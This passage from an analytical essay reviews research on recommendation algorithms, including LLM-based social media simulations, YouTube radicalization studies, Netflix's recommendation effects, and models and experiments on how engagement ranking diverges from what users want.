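Larooij and Törnberg concluded that these problems can arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization", but their simulation filled half of each timeline using a simple engagement ranking. Five of the ten posts came from accounts the user followed, and the other five were posts from strangers chosen for their high engagement.

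A better test is another version of the simulation, in which the five posts from strangers were the most recent ones, regardless of engagement. The Gini coefficient fell to 0.51 for followers and 0.73 for reposts. The most popular user had 56 followers on average, down from 203, while the average user had 6.9 in both versions. So engagement ranking produced much of the inequality, apparently because it gave popular posts more exposure, which made them more popular. Some inequality remained, as we'd expect when people can still repost.

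The division by party didn't shrink, and the association between partisanship and influence grew stronger. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more among unfiltered ones. Another version, which favoured posts that a classifier rated as empathetic and well reasoned, raised the proportion of links across parties to about 13% and substantially weakened the association between partisanship and influence. It also concentrated attention on a few high-scoring posts. The simulation thus supports attributing much of the inequality to the objective and most of the segregation to the users' own choices.

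All of this depends on whether a language model that plays a Republican behaves like one. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) tests this with the same simulation; Törnberg co-wrote both papers. The original user descriptions included statements such as "You are a strong Democrat", the user's 2020 vote, and lists of people and organisations the user loved or hated. Michailidis and colleagues removed these a layer at a time but kept each user's ideology ("slightly liberal", for instance), main political concerns and personal details.

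With the full descriptions, users formed virtually no links across parties. As partisan statements were removed, such links became much more common and approached the 21.5% that another study had found among American state legislators on Twitter. The platform stayed the same throughout. The users were also too hostile before they had interacted with anyone. The gap between their ratings of their own party and the other was 15 points wider, on a scale of 0 to 100, than among the survey respondents they were based on. Every simulated Democrat called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every simulated Republican said the same of Democrats.

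Michailidis and colleagues suspect that a survey records people's positions but not how much they care about them, and that the model then acts on every answer all the time. A man who votes Republican but mostly thinks about fishing would then always act as a partisan. Adding a line about loving or hating soccer to the descriptions didn't make the users any less partisan. No version of the descriptions matched all the real-world figures, and those figures come from legislators and people who follow politicians, who are probably more partisan than most users.

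This is a serious objection to the finding about segregation, which had persisted after engagement ranking was removed. The link between partisanship and influence had also persisted, and it too weakened as the partisan statements disappeared. The objection applies less directly to unequal attention, which Michailidis and colleagues didn't measure.

Even the layout of user descriptions can affect a simulation's results. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, gave 100 simulated users the same descriptions as either bullet points or prose, and measured how much users interacted with people who shared their views. On a scale from −1 to 1, changing the layout shifted the result by 0.194 when GPT-5.2 simulated the users and by 0.002 when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Larooij and Törnberg had found the same broad patterns with two other models, which is some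 evidence that their results don't depend on the choice of model, but doesn't show whether they depend on how the users were described.

Some evidence does suggest that simulated users can respond to content as people do. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) showed real tweets to 13,835 simulated users and added verified news to their feeds. Two extra news posts in a feed of 40 raised news from 1.1% to 7.6% of the users' actions, and four raised it to 12.0%. The effect had the same direction as in a field experiment with people, and roughly the same size relative to the amount of news added. But the human study measured how much news people watched, while Li and colleagues counted likes, comments, reposts and follows. The match also covers only one simple response to one kind of post, so a model could reproduce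 it and still be wrong about whom people follow over thousands of steps.

In the same simulation, moving two added news posts to the top of the feed raised news to 40.8% of actions, a much larger effect than doubling the number of added posts. Real users also pay more attention to what comes first, but the size of the effect may be specific to language models, which received all 40 posts at once instead of scrolling through them.

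The main limitation of these simulations for studying volume is that the simulated users are so alike. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) notes that such users reproduce political clustering well, but that researchers have had difficulty getting them to behave toxically or write varied posts. In a real pool, the most extreme content comes from the few people who post things that hardly anyone else would. If 500 simulated users all write like the same fairly polite author, a million of their posts might contain nothing very extreme for a selector to find. Larooij and Törnberg also kept the number of users at 500 in every version, so their simulation tests the effect of changing the ranking but not of enlarging the pool.

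## What users look for and choose

Real audiences include a small minority who look for material that most people would avoid. In *Right-Wing YouTube*, Munger and Phillips (2022) argue that far-right videos did well on YouTube because many people already wanted something like them and the site made such videos cheap to supply.

A political YouTube video may need only one person with a laptop, while a television programme needs a studio crew, editors and producers. An hour of talk can take an hour to make. Fans can pay the host directly, through monthly donations or by buying messages that the host reads out during a live stream. The psychologist Jordan Peterson received more than $33,000 a month in donations before he closed his account with the donation service Patreon. A host with a small but devoted following can therefore make a living without advertisers.

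On the demand side, Munger and Phillips drew on research into cable television, which found that many people used the extra channels to avoid the news. People choose what to watch, and some have reasons, such as unemployment or isolation, to be drawn to the far right before they see any of its videos. If nothing on television matched their views, they watched whatever came closest, and they switched when something closer appeared.

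The recommender plays a role in this account by automatically matching videos to tastes. Munger and Phillips doubted that it gave moderate people extreme tastes. They sorted right-wing channels into conservatives, the "alt-lite" and the openly white nationalist "alt-right", and followed their audiences over time. Viewing of the extreme right had been falling since the middle of 2017, well before YouTube changed its algorithm in January 2019 to demote such videos. Most of the later growth came from mainstream conservatives. If the algorithm had been pushing viewers steadily further right, the most extreme channels would probably have gained the most.

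Manoel Horta Ribeiro led a study that traced nearly six million commenters across 349 channels and found that people who commented on milder channels were more likely to comment on alt-right ones later. Munger and Phillips criticised the study in a working paper, and Horta Ribeiro (2019) replied in *Comments on "A Supply and Demand Framework for YouTube Politics"*. He argued that demand alone couldn't explain the shift to alt-right channels, because the alt-right seemed to be drawing in new people, not just serving white nationalists who had finally found channels that matched their views. He also pointed out that YouTube had banned the first, third and fifth most-viewed alt-right channels in his data, so views may have fallen because the videos were gone.

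The bans are a serious problem for interpreting the viewing figures, since a fall in views can mean less demand, less supply or both. The migration is harder to interpret. These hosts often appear as guests on each other's shows, so a viewer could move from a mild channel to an extreme one without following a recommendation. Horta Ribeiro acknowledged that his study hadn't shown a noteworthy effect from the algorithm. It hadn't ruled one out either, because it covered only a couple of months of recommendations in 2019 and didn't include personalised ones.

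### How viewers reach extreme videos

In a 2021 study, Homa Hosseinmardi and several co-authors examined the browsing records of a large representative sample. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, by Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), summarises the study as finding that people often reached extreme videos through links on other websites and not through YouTube's recommendations.

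People who watched radical videos also tended to visit similar material elsewhere on the web. Their viewing of radical videos didn't increase over the months or during long sessions, according to a later paper by Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. This is evidence against the "rabbit hole", in which each recommendation leads to something more extreme, because viewing should then become more extreme during a session. But these are averages, so a small group's viewing could still have become more extreme.

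Liu and colleagues also describe a study by Chen and others, who recorded the browsing of a national sample after YouTube's 2019 changes. Few people watched extreme channels, and those who did tended to subscribe to them and to hold more hostile attitudes towards women.

Subscribing to a channel is a deliberate choice and so fairly good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how the subscriber first found the channel. Someone who discovered it through a recommendation in 2018 and then subscribed would later appear to have sought it out unprompted. Outside links have the same weakness, since whoever posted the link may have found the video through a recommendation.

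After Parler, a right-wing social network, shut down, its users found conspiracy material on other sites and consumed about as much of it overall as before, according to research that Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite. The users evidently wanted the material enough to look for it.

### Bots that replay a person's history

Browsing records don't show what YouTube offered people, and audits in which automated accounts click on whatever the site recommends don't show what people would choose to watch. Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to capture both with bots that start out by copying a real person's viewing.

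The histories came from the desktop browsing of a panel of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. In early 2023, the researchers logged four bots into separate Google accounts and had each watch the same 60 videos that one panel member had watched, in the same order. The bots watched each video for half as long as the person had, up to ten minutes. This gave YouTube's recommender the same information about all four bots.

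After the 60th video, the four bots began choosing videos in different ways. One kept replaying the person's history for another 60 videos. Another always chose the video at the top of the sidebar. The remaining two chose at random, one from the top 30 videos in the sidebar and the other from the top 15 on the homepage.

Each video received a score for the politics of its channel, with an average of 0, a standard deviation of 0.08 and higher numbers further to the right. The researchers then calculated

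$$\text{preference}=\text{score}_{\text{replayed history}}-\text{score}_{\text{recommended path}}$$

A positive result means the person watched videos further to the right than the recommender would have shown someone who only followed its recommendations.

They did this for 125 histories, of which 32 were centrist and 93 came from the group that watched the most far-right news. That group made up only 1.12% of all histories, so a random sample of 125 would have contained one or two from it.

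For the centrists, the four bots watched similar material. For the far-right viewers, the three bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the person had watched, and the gap was widest for people with the most extreme histories. For the bot that followed the top of the sidebar, each extra far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by about 0.003, so 20 more would widen it by about 0.06, or three quarters of a standard deviation. After a recent burst of far-right viewing, people's own viewing also moved further right than their recommendations did.

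So in early 2023 YouTube was not, on average, pulling these viewers further right than they went themselves. But the panel members had used YouTube with its recommendations switched on, so the "preference" in the formula can't be taken as what they would have watched without a recommender. Suppose a man's sidebar always contains 30 videos, one of them far-right, and he always clicks on that one. His replayed history is entirely far-right, while a bot choosing at random from the same sidebar gets one far-right video in 30. The formula attributes the whole gap to his preference, although the recommender showed him every one of those videos. We can't tell from the experiment whether he would have searched for them if it hadn't.

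The results also apply only to YouTube after 2019. The company claimed that its changes that year reduced the time people spent watching "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50–70%. Hosseinmardi and colleagues note that nobody outside the company can recreate the older system to test this claim. If it is right, it is evidence for the objective explanation, or at least against a pure demand explanation, because a change to the algorithm removed at least half of this viewing while people's tastes presumably stayed much the same.

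A second experiment tested what happens when someone loses interest in the far right. The bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to a centrist's history. After about 30 more videos, the sidebar showed almost no far-right videos. A few still appeared on the homepage after 90, and they took longer to fade if the bot had first watched 120 far-right videos.

The bots got through months of viewing in two or three days. The study included only people who had watched at least 140 videos in the 15 months. At that minimum rate, a person would take about three months to watch 30 videos. A former enthusiast who rarely uses YouTube might therefore keep seeing videos about his old interests for quite a while.

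### Changing the menu

Observing people or copying their behaviour does not show what they would have chosen from a different selection. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested this in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site they built to resemble YouTube. The 2023 version of the paper describes three of the experiments, with 7,851 participants.

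Participants first answered a survey. About a week later, they watched a real YouTube video on gun control or the minimum wage, then chose the next one from four others on the same subject. They watched up to five videos this way and could skip the rest of any video after 30 seconds. Some participants always got a balanced menu, with two videos on each side of the issue. Others got a slanted menu, with three videos that agreed with the one they had just watched and one that disagreed. Participants took a second survey immediately after watching.

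The slanted menu raised the conservative share of the videos that conservatives chose by 13 percentage points, and the liberal share of those that liberals chose by 5. Liu and colleagues calculate that people choosing at random would have shifted by about 12 points. Conservatives therefore responded to the menu about as much as people with no preference between the sides would have, while liberals partly resisted it.

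The first video also affected later choices, but only when the menus were slanted. Among participants with moderate views who got slanted menus, those who started with a conservative video chose far fewer liberal videos than those who started with a liberal one. With balanced menus, the first video made no difference. It evidently affected viewing because the algorithm went on to offer more like it, not because a single video gave people a taste for more of the same.

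This evidence counts against the idea that people will find what they want however a platform orders its content. But the experiment made finding it unusually hard, because participants could choose only from the four videos on the screen, whereas a bored or annoyed viewer on YouTube can search for something else.

The effects on opinions were much smaller. Most comparisons showed no detectable change on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The exceptions came from the third experiment, where the slanted menu moved conservatives by 0.03 and moderates who began with a conservative video by 0.05. A shift of 0.04 would result if 16% of people moved one step to the right on every five-point question.

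The slanted menu was more one-sided than YouTube's own recommendations, so these results don't depend on how moderate the site had become after 2019. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, and a year's viewing could have a larger effect. The menus also weren't personalised, and findings about the minimum wage may not apply to white nationalism.

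Liu and colleagues also warn that they could have missed an effect on a small, susceptible group. If 1% of participants had moved by 0.5, half the length of the scale, and nobody else had moved, the average would have changed by only 0.005. An experiment of this size would almost certainly miss that, but on a platform with two billion users, 1% is 20 million people. The experiments give no evidence that such a group exists, but they do make it unlikely that one evening of slanted recommendations has a large effect on most people.

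### What comes first

A recommender can also affect choices without changing which options users see. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's r/popular feed, which lists posts that are attracting attention. The experiment ran in August 2025, using screenshots from July. Each screenshot contained ten posts, and participants picked one to three that they wanted to read more about.

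Participants saw the same ten posts in different rotations, so a post that was first for one person was sixth for another, while its neighbours stayed mostly the same. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place reduced its odds of being picked by about 40%. If a quarter of people would pick a post at the top, about 17% would pick it further down.

Hardly any participants noticed this. When asked how they had chosen, 94% mentioned the content of the posts and 4.6% mentioned position. Content did matter, as being interested in a post's topic greatly increased the odds of picking it. Participants did not think that the higher posts were better or more trustworthy. But people can sincerely believe that they chose for themselves even when the order changed their choice, so asking them why they watch something is a poor test of the demand explanation.

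The participants looked at a still picture of ten posts and had two minutes to choose. Position might matter much more on a phone, where many people never scroll down to the tenth post.

Netflix has a much larger choice to arrange. It offers about 7,000 titles in the United States, yet the great majority of the viewing that comes from its recommendations starts in the first ten titles of the first ten rows. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated how much viewing the choice of those titles adds, using the records of about two million American users from 18 February to 25 March 2025. (All but one of them worked for Netflix and had a financial stake in it, and the other was a paid contractor.) In simplified form, their model gives the probability that user *i* watches title *j* on a given day as

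$$P_{ij}=\frac{\exp(v_{ij}+\beta_j r_{ij})}{1+\sum_k \exp(v_{ik}+\beta_k r_{ik})}$$

where $v_{ij}$ is the user's taste for the title, $r_{ij}$ is 1 if Netflix recommends it to the user and 0 if not, and $\beta_j$ is the boost that a recommendation gives it. The sum runs over all titles *k*, and the 1 in the denominator stands for watching nothing.

The researchers used partly random variation in what Netflix shows similar users to separate taste from the boost of being recommended. They then checked the model against an experiment that changed which kinds of title people saw. Its predictions of what people would watch instead had a correlation of 0.86 with what they watched.

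In the model, replacing Netflix's recommendations with random ones would reduce the chance that a user watches anything on a given day by 16%. Showing everyone the most popular titles would reduce it by 12%, and using a standard method from about 2015 would reduce it by 4%. These may be underestimates, because users who kept seeing bad suggestions would presumably stop paying attention to them.

Netflix's economists also put the share of viewing that comes through recommendations at about 80%. The figure rests partly on a 2015 paper, and *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) repeats it. The 80% and the 16% are compatible because many people who click on a recommended film would have watched it anyway, or would have watched something else. A video can get viewers mostly through recommendations even though the recommender adds little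 to its audience. The opposite can happen if a recommender introduces people to a channel and they then return to it on their own.

The 16% concerns whether people watch at all. The effect on which title they watch is much larger. Zielnicki and colleagues compared users to whom Netflix chose to recommend a title with average users who didn't see the recommendation. They attributed 51.3% of the difference in viewing to selection, meaning that the chosen users were more likely to watch the title anyway. They attributed 6.8% to exposure, the effect the recommendation would have on an average user. The remaining 41.9% came from targeting, because the people Netflix picks respond more strongly to the recommendation than average users do.

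To see what these percentages imply, suppose that one in 1,000 average users would watch a title without a recommendation. The model's finding that a recommendation roughly triples an average user's chance then gives the following numbers of viewers per 1,000 users. (The percentages are averages across titles, so no single title need fit them.)

| | Not recommended | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Average users | 1 | 3 |
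| Users whom Netflix picks | 16 | 30 |

Taste matters a lot, since the picked users are 16 times as likely as the others to watch the title unprompted, but the recommendation still nearly doubles their viewing. In the model, recommending a given title gives it the same boost for everyone, so the picked users respond more strongly only because of their tastes and what else is on offer to them. Taste and recommendation therefore interact and can't be neatly separated, as with the pool and the ranking in the invented example earlier.

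Targeting helped moderately popular titles the most. Users already know the biggest hits, and very obscure titles appeal to too few people for the system to identify those people reliably. Aridor and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment. For 60 days between February and April 2025, Netflix withheld its latest improvements from some of 8.5 million subscribers. Those who got the improvements watched more overall, and their viewing shifted from the most popular titles towards moderately popular ones. Viewing of the most obscure titles changed very little.

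On Netflix, targeting mostly helps people find a series they like. But the far-right audience that Munger and Phillips described is also sizeable and has specific tastes, and targeting serves that kind of audience best. If YouTube's recommender works similarly, it could greatly increase how much people watch a fringe channel without changing anyone's politics. This is a guess, because Netflix chooses its own catalogue and YouTube has tried to demote some of its fringe content.

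The Netflix estimate also shares a problem with the replayed histories. The model infers a user's tastes from what they have already watched, and Netflix recommended much of it. The table's estimate of taste may therefore include effects of earlier recommendations.

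## How engagement departs from what users want

Netflix's economists inferred people's tastes from what they had watched, and most recommenders do something similar. The inference works if people watch things because they want to and would like more of them. But people also do things they would rather not. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who goes by the guest's behaviour refills the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will take it away.

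Online behaviour can also be a poor guide to what users want. Someone may open a cruel post out of curiosity, reply to a stranger only to tell him he is wrong, or fall asleep while videos play. All of this counts as engagement, so a recommender may show them more of the same.

What people say they want can also mislead. Smitha Milli and her co-authors note in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that economists have traditionally trusted choices more than survey answers, which may predict behaviour badly or reflect what people think the researcher wants to hear. A man who asks for documentaries and watches wrestling every night may have poor self-control, or he may love wrestling and be embarrassed about it. His stated and revealed preferences differ, so at least one of them is a poor guide to what he wants, but the difference doesn't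 show which one.

### Two selves sharing a feed

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan built a mathematical model of the potato chip problem in which two selves share control of one person's scrolling. The impulsive self reacts only to the post on the screen. If the post appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, the deliberating self decides whether to stay. The deliberating self also decides whether to open the app, and it knows how the impulsive self behaves. The model counts only the deliberating self's benefit as the user's welfare.

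Four quantities describe a feed and its user. The first, *v*, is the average value of a post to the deliberating self while that self is still interested. The second, *W*, is the value of spending the same time elsewhere. The third, *q*, is the probability that the deliberating self wants another post after each one. The fourth, *p*, is the probability that a post makes the impulsive self want another. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content, after the British word for food that makes you want more.

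A visit has two phases. In the first, the user sees posts that the deliberating self wants, on average 1/(1 − *q*) of them, and each brings a net benefit of *v* − *W*. In the second, the deliberating self has had enough but can't leave until a post fails to hook the impulsive self. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) unwanted posts on average, and each of them wastes time worth *W*. Adding the phases together gives

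$$E[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$E[S]=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

where *T* is the number of posts the user sees, which is the model's measure of engagement, and *S* is the user's welfare. If the second expression is negative, the user never opens the app, and both quantities are zero.

These formulas show when more engagement means less welfare. Suppose that a company changes its feed so that the average visit has Δ*N* more wanted posts and Δ*M* more unwanted ones, while *v* and *W* stay the same. Engagement rises by Δ*N* + Δ*M*. Welfare changes by (*v* − *W*)Δ*N* − *W*Δ*M*, so it falls whenever

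$$W\,\Delta M > (v-W)\,\Delta N$$

If a wanted post is worth 1.5 to a user, an unwanted post is worth 0, and the time spent on either would have been worth 1 elsewhere, each unwanted post cancels the net benefit of two wanted ones.

For example, a company might test two replacements for its feed. Feed A holds users' interest for longer when they deliberate about whether to keep scrolling, while Feed B tempts them more strongly to keep scrolling on impulse.

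| | Starting feed | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the deliberating self wants another post (*q*) | 0.90 | 0.923 | 0.90 |
| Chance a post hooks the impulsive self (*p*) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Wanted posts per visit | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| Unwanted posts per visit | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Engagement (total posts) | 11 | 14 | 14 |
| Welfare | 4 | 5.5 | 1 |

Both replacements raise engagement from 11 posts to 14, so a company that measures only engagement can't tell them apart. But Feed A makes the user better off and Feed B takes away three quarters of the original benefit.

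If the company keeps making Feed B more moreish, engagement rises to 15 posts at *p* = 0.833, where welfare reaches zero. Just beyond that point the user gives up the app and engagement drops to zero, which would explain why some very heavy users suddenly delete their accounts. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, if a company can vary only moreishness, the feed that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit.

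Moreishness isn't always bad, though, because moreish posts may also be better. Suppose *v* is 1.5 + *p*, with *q* still at 0.9. Welfare then rises with moreishness until *p* is about 0.68, where the user sees 12 posts per visit and gets a benefit of 9.7. Engagement keeps rising until *p* is about 0.93, where the user sees 24 posts per visit and gets no benefit from them.

Engagement and welfare can diverge even when users don't act on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the most engaging feed differs from the best one for the user, either it tempts the user more strongly to keep scrolling on impulse or it holds their interest for longer with less valuable posts. For example, someone who needs to fix a tap will watch all ten parts of a repair series when one short video would have been enough.

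The model also extends to menus, such as YouTube's list of suggested videos. Each extra thumbnail makes the deliberating self more likely to find something good, but it also makes the impulsive self more likely to get hooked. If each thumbnail independently has a 10% chance of hooking the impulsive self, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will. More choice can therefore make even a person with good taste worse off, which the explanation from volume and choice usually leaves out.

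Kleinberg and colleagues leave profit out of their model and assume that the company wants its users to be happy, but the company can observe only *T*, not *S*. Kinder managers wouldn't help unless they also found something better to measure. They could look for clues, such as whether fewer people open the app while those who do stay longer, or whether people leave as soon as the app suggests a break. Minimising regret alone wouldn't work, because people who never open the app have no use to regret.

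Kleinberg and colleagues' model assumes that users judge correctly, on average, what a visit will be worth to them, so it can't represent people who keep opening the app but would be better off without it. They cite experiments by Tromholt and by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people who stayed off social media appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier. Unchanged happiness fits the model if the feed has pushed welfare close to zero, but increased happiness doesn't fit unless people misjudge what the app does for them. They also cite Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital Addiction* (2022) as evidence that people have trouble controlling their use, and that habit may play a major role in overuse. Their own model leaves out habit, since its users and posts never change.

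The claim that engagement departs from what users want also rests on a philosophical assumption, that people know best what they want when they deliberate. Most people would accept this about eating potato chips. It is less obvious for a tired nurse who watches an hour of silly videos after a shift and says in a survey that she ought to have read a book.

### What Twitter users said about their tweets

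In February 2023, Milli and colleagues measured the gap between engagement and what users want on Twitter. They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. The researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they reported the emotions it expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

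The table below shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
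| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. The ranked tweets were also angrier when GPT-4, rather than the participants, labelled the tweets, so the difference didn't come only from how the participants read them.

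The last two rows are the most important here. Across all tweets, people wanted the ranked ones slightly more, so by this measure the common claim that engagement ranking gives people what they don't want is wrong on average, though it is right for political tweets. The ranked feed also made people both happier and angrier, and its overall advantage was very small given that the alternative was a simple list of the latest tweets.

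When Milli and colleagues asked users about each tweet, users wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones. This also contradicts a good defence of ranking, which is that it gives people what they would have picked for themselves. On that view, people might follow fairly calm accounts but prefer the angrier things those accounts post, and they have no button for saying so.

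The participants came from a website for paid survey work, and they were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study recorded each feed at only a single moment, so it doesn't show whether feeling worse about the other side after reading a tweet lasts until the next day.

### Values, likes and angry replies

Researchers found a larger gap when they compared feeds with people's values instead of asking about single posts. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They used the psychologist Schwartz's list of 19 basic human values, which includes caring, tradition and societal security. A language model labelled the values each post expressed, and the researchers used each participant's stated values to produce a ranking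 for that person.

The researchers then looked at the posts from accounts a person followed and estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the For You feed. They compared the results with each person's own values using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They did the same for the posts people liked, reposted and replied to.

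| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by followed accounts | about 0.30 | about 0.30 |
| What the ranking amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| What users reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| What users liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| What users replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that shared their values, but X's ranking then favoured posts that fitted those values less well. It raised posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and lowered posts about caring, dependability and protecting nature. In a second study, the correlation between users' values and the values the ranking amplified was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04), so the ranking may fit Republicans' values but not Democrats'.

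Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly like and repost things they agree with, but they often reply to argue. The code Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, and the ratio was still ten in X's August 2026 weights. A Democrat who criticises a stranger's post in a reply could therefore see more posts like it, reply to some of those, and see still more. Republicans would be less exposed to this cycle because the posts they replied to were closer to their own values.

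This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers had 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagements. If that percentage refers to the same data, the figures for replies rest on about 65 replies from both parties combined. The study was also observational. The researchers did not change the weight on replies to see whether the feed improved, and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

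Stanford HAI's account of the study goes further than the paper, reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The table shows the opposite for likes and reposts, which were the great majority of engagements. If replies cause the problem, a company could fix much of it by changing only the weight on replies, while still ranking by engagement.

People's values are also an imperfect guide to what they want in a feed. Someone who cares most about kindness may open X to read about football, and someone who cares most about public safety may not want to read about burglaries. The correlation of −0.23 shows that the ranking favoured values that Democrats rank low, but not that Democrats disliked the posts. Milli and colleagues asked users about each tweet, which is a more direct measure of what they want, and found a gap only for politics.

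### Hiding toxic posts

Neither study shows how removing unpleasant posts affects engagement. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a field experiment. The researchers asked 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube to install a browser extension that tracked their activity, according to *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (ProMarket, 2025), a summary by one of them. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group and left the other participants' feeds unchanged. In the paper's January 2023 draft, 6.6% of the content users would have seen was classified as toxic.

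People who saw less toxic content spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. Their own posts and comments were also less toxic. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also ran a survey experiment, which indicated that toxic content makes people curious and that what engages people isn't necessarily good for them.

Hiding any posts gives people less to read, so time spent might fall a little even if the hidden posts weren't toxic. The curiosity finding matters because it shows that toxic posts also draw people in by making them curious. It is a clear example of how the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model might work, since people can be curious about an ugly argument without wanting to see more like it tomorrow.

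A company that ran this experiment on its own users and looked only at time spent would conclude that hiding insults had made its product worse. It would then presumably stop hiding them, even though nobody at the company likes insults and most of its users may not either.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, ranking posts by stated preferences, on the tweets they had already collected. Each participant had rated about twenty tweets. The researchers scored each tweet 1 for "yes, I want to see tweets like this", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then took each participant's ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This comes close to the most direct test of the objective explanation described earlier, because only the objective changes while the user and the pool of tweets stay the same.

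The new feed's tweets were less angry, sad and partisan than those in Twitter's own ranking. They also contained less hostility between the political sides and made readers happier. So the objective affects how much anger people see, even with only twenty tweets to choose from.

However, the feed based on what users said they wanted was less hostile almost entirely because it removed attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. The feed was also less partisan, mainly because it dropped tweets by the reader's opponents. Compared with Twitter's ranking, it made no significant difference to how people felt about either side after reading.

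Regretted use and hostility between groups are separate harms, and a feed can reduce the first without reducing the second. That is a drawback for anyone who wants recommenders to reduce political hatred. An earlier paper by Agan and others found that ranking by stated preferences on Facebook reduced favouritism towards people's own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues found no such benefit for politics, possibly because people favour their own party on reflection as well as by reflex.

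The twenty-tweet pool limits this result. Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of the tweets, so there may have been few polite ones from the other side to choose. Milli and colleagues also tested breaking ties between equally scored tweets in favour of the one without hostility, instead of at random. This greatly reduced hostility without filling the feed with tweets from the reader's own side. It worked because the scores had only three levels, which produced many ties. But the resulting ranking is no longer based purely on what users want, because the researchers decided that hostility was bad and wrote that into the formula.

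In his exchange with Vendrov, Shah worried that reflective judgements would be too scarce for this kind of remedy. Milli and colleagues avoided that shortage by ranking only tweets that people had rated, which no platform can do. Kleinberg and colleagues agree that surveys yield orders of magnitude less data than behaviour does. They suggest using surveys to check whether engagement and satisfaction move together, and relying on engagement only where they do. However, Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed at a workshop that many platforms already predict survey answers and use those predictions in ranking, and that this can make users more likely to keep coming back.

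Shah also worried that the people who give judgements wouldn't be typical of all users. This is hard to fix without making the shortage of data worse. If a company pools everyone's answers, people who like filling in surveys decide what everybody else sees. If it predicts each person's wishes separately, it may have only a handful of answers from most users and none from many. None of these studies shows how well a platform could manage this trade-off.

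In Milli and colleagues' study, the tweets people said they wanted made them happier than the tweets Twitter selected. This is some evidence against the worry that people would reject harmless fun if they reflected on what they wanted. But participants rated only about twenty tweets, which is quite different from using a feed for a month, and they had no chance to get bored and leave.

A small study of young Americans also bears on this. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 people aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources in a mock feed. The researchers had deliberately left out people without such a gap, so the study isn't a measure of how common the gap is. (It was common among their recruits. Of the 38 who passed the other checks,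 only four didn't have one.)

The participants then built a news feed for an imaginary person, and they rated their feeds as more satisfying than one that maximised engagement. The feeds were also higher in quality. Kim and colleagues had them choose for somebody else because people who choose for themselves may try to look good. The drawback is that people may choose worthier content for a stranger than they would want themselves. However, although the participants put accuracy and diversity first, they also kept posts that they thought the person would find entertaining or relevant.

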